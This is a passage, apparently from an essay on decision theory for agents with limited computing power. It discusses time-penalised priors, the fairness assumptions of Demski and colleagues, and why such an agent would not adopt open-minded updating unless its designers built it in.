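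Where fairness does hold, the theorems give the agent no reason to weaken its time penalty. If it switched to a = 1/2, it would turn down trades that it should accept according to S_Kt. But Demski and colleagues themselves warn that the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power make a terrible prior. They want such an agent to act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet know how to define observations for an agent that learns by calculating. An agent that starts with a steep time penalty and meets their assumptions wouldn't adopt open-minded revision on its own, so its designers would have to build that in from the start.
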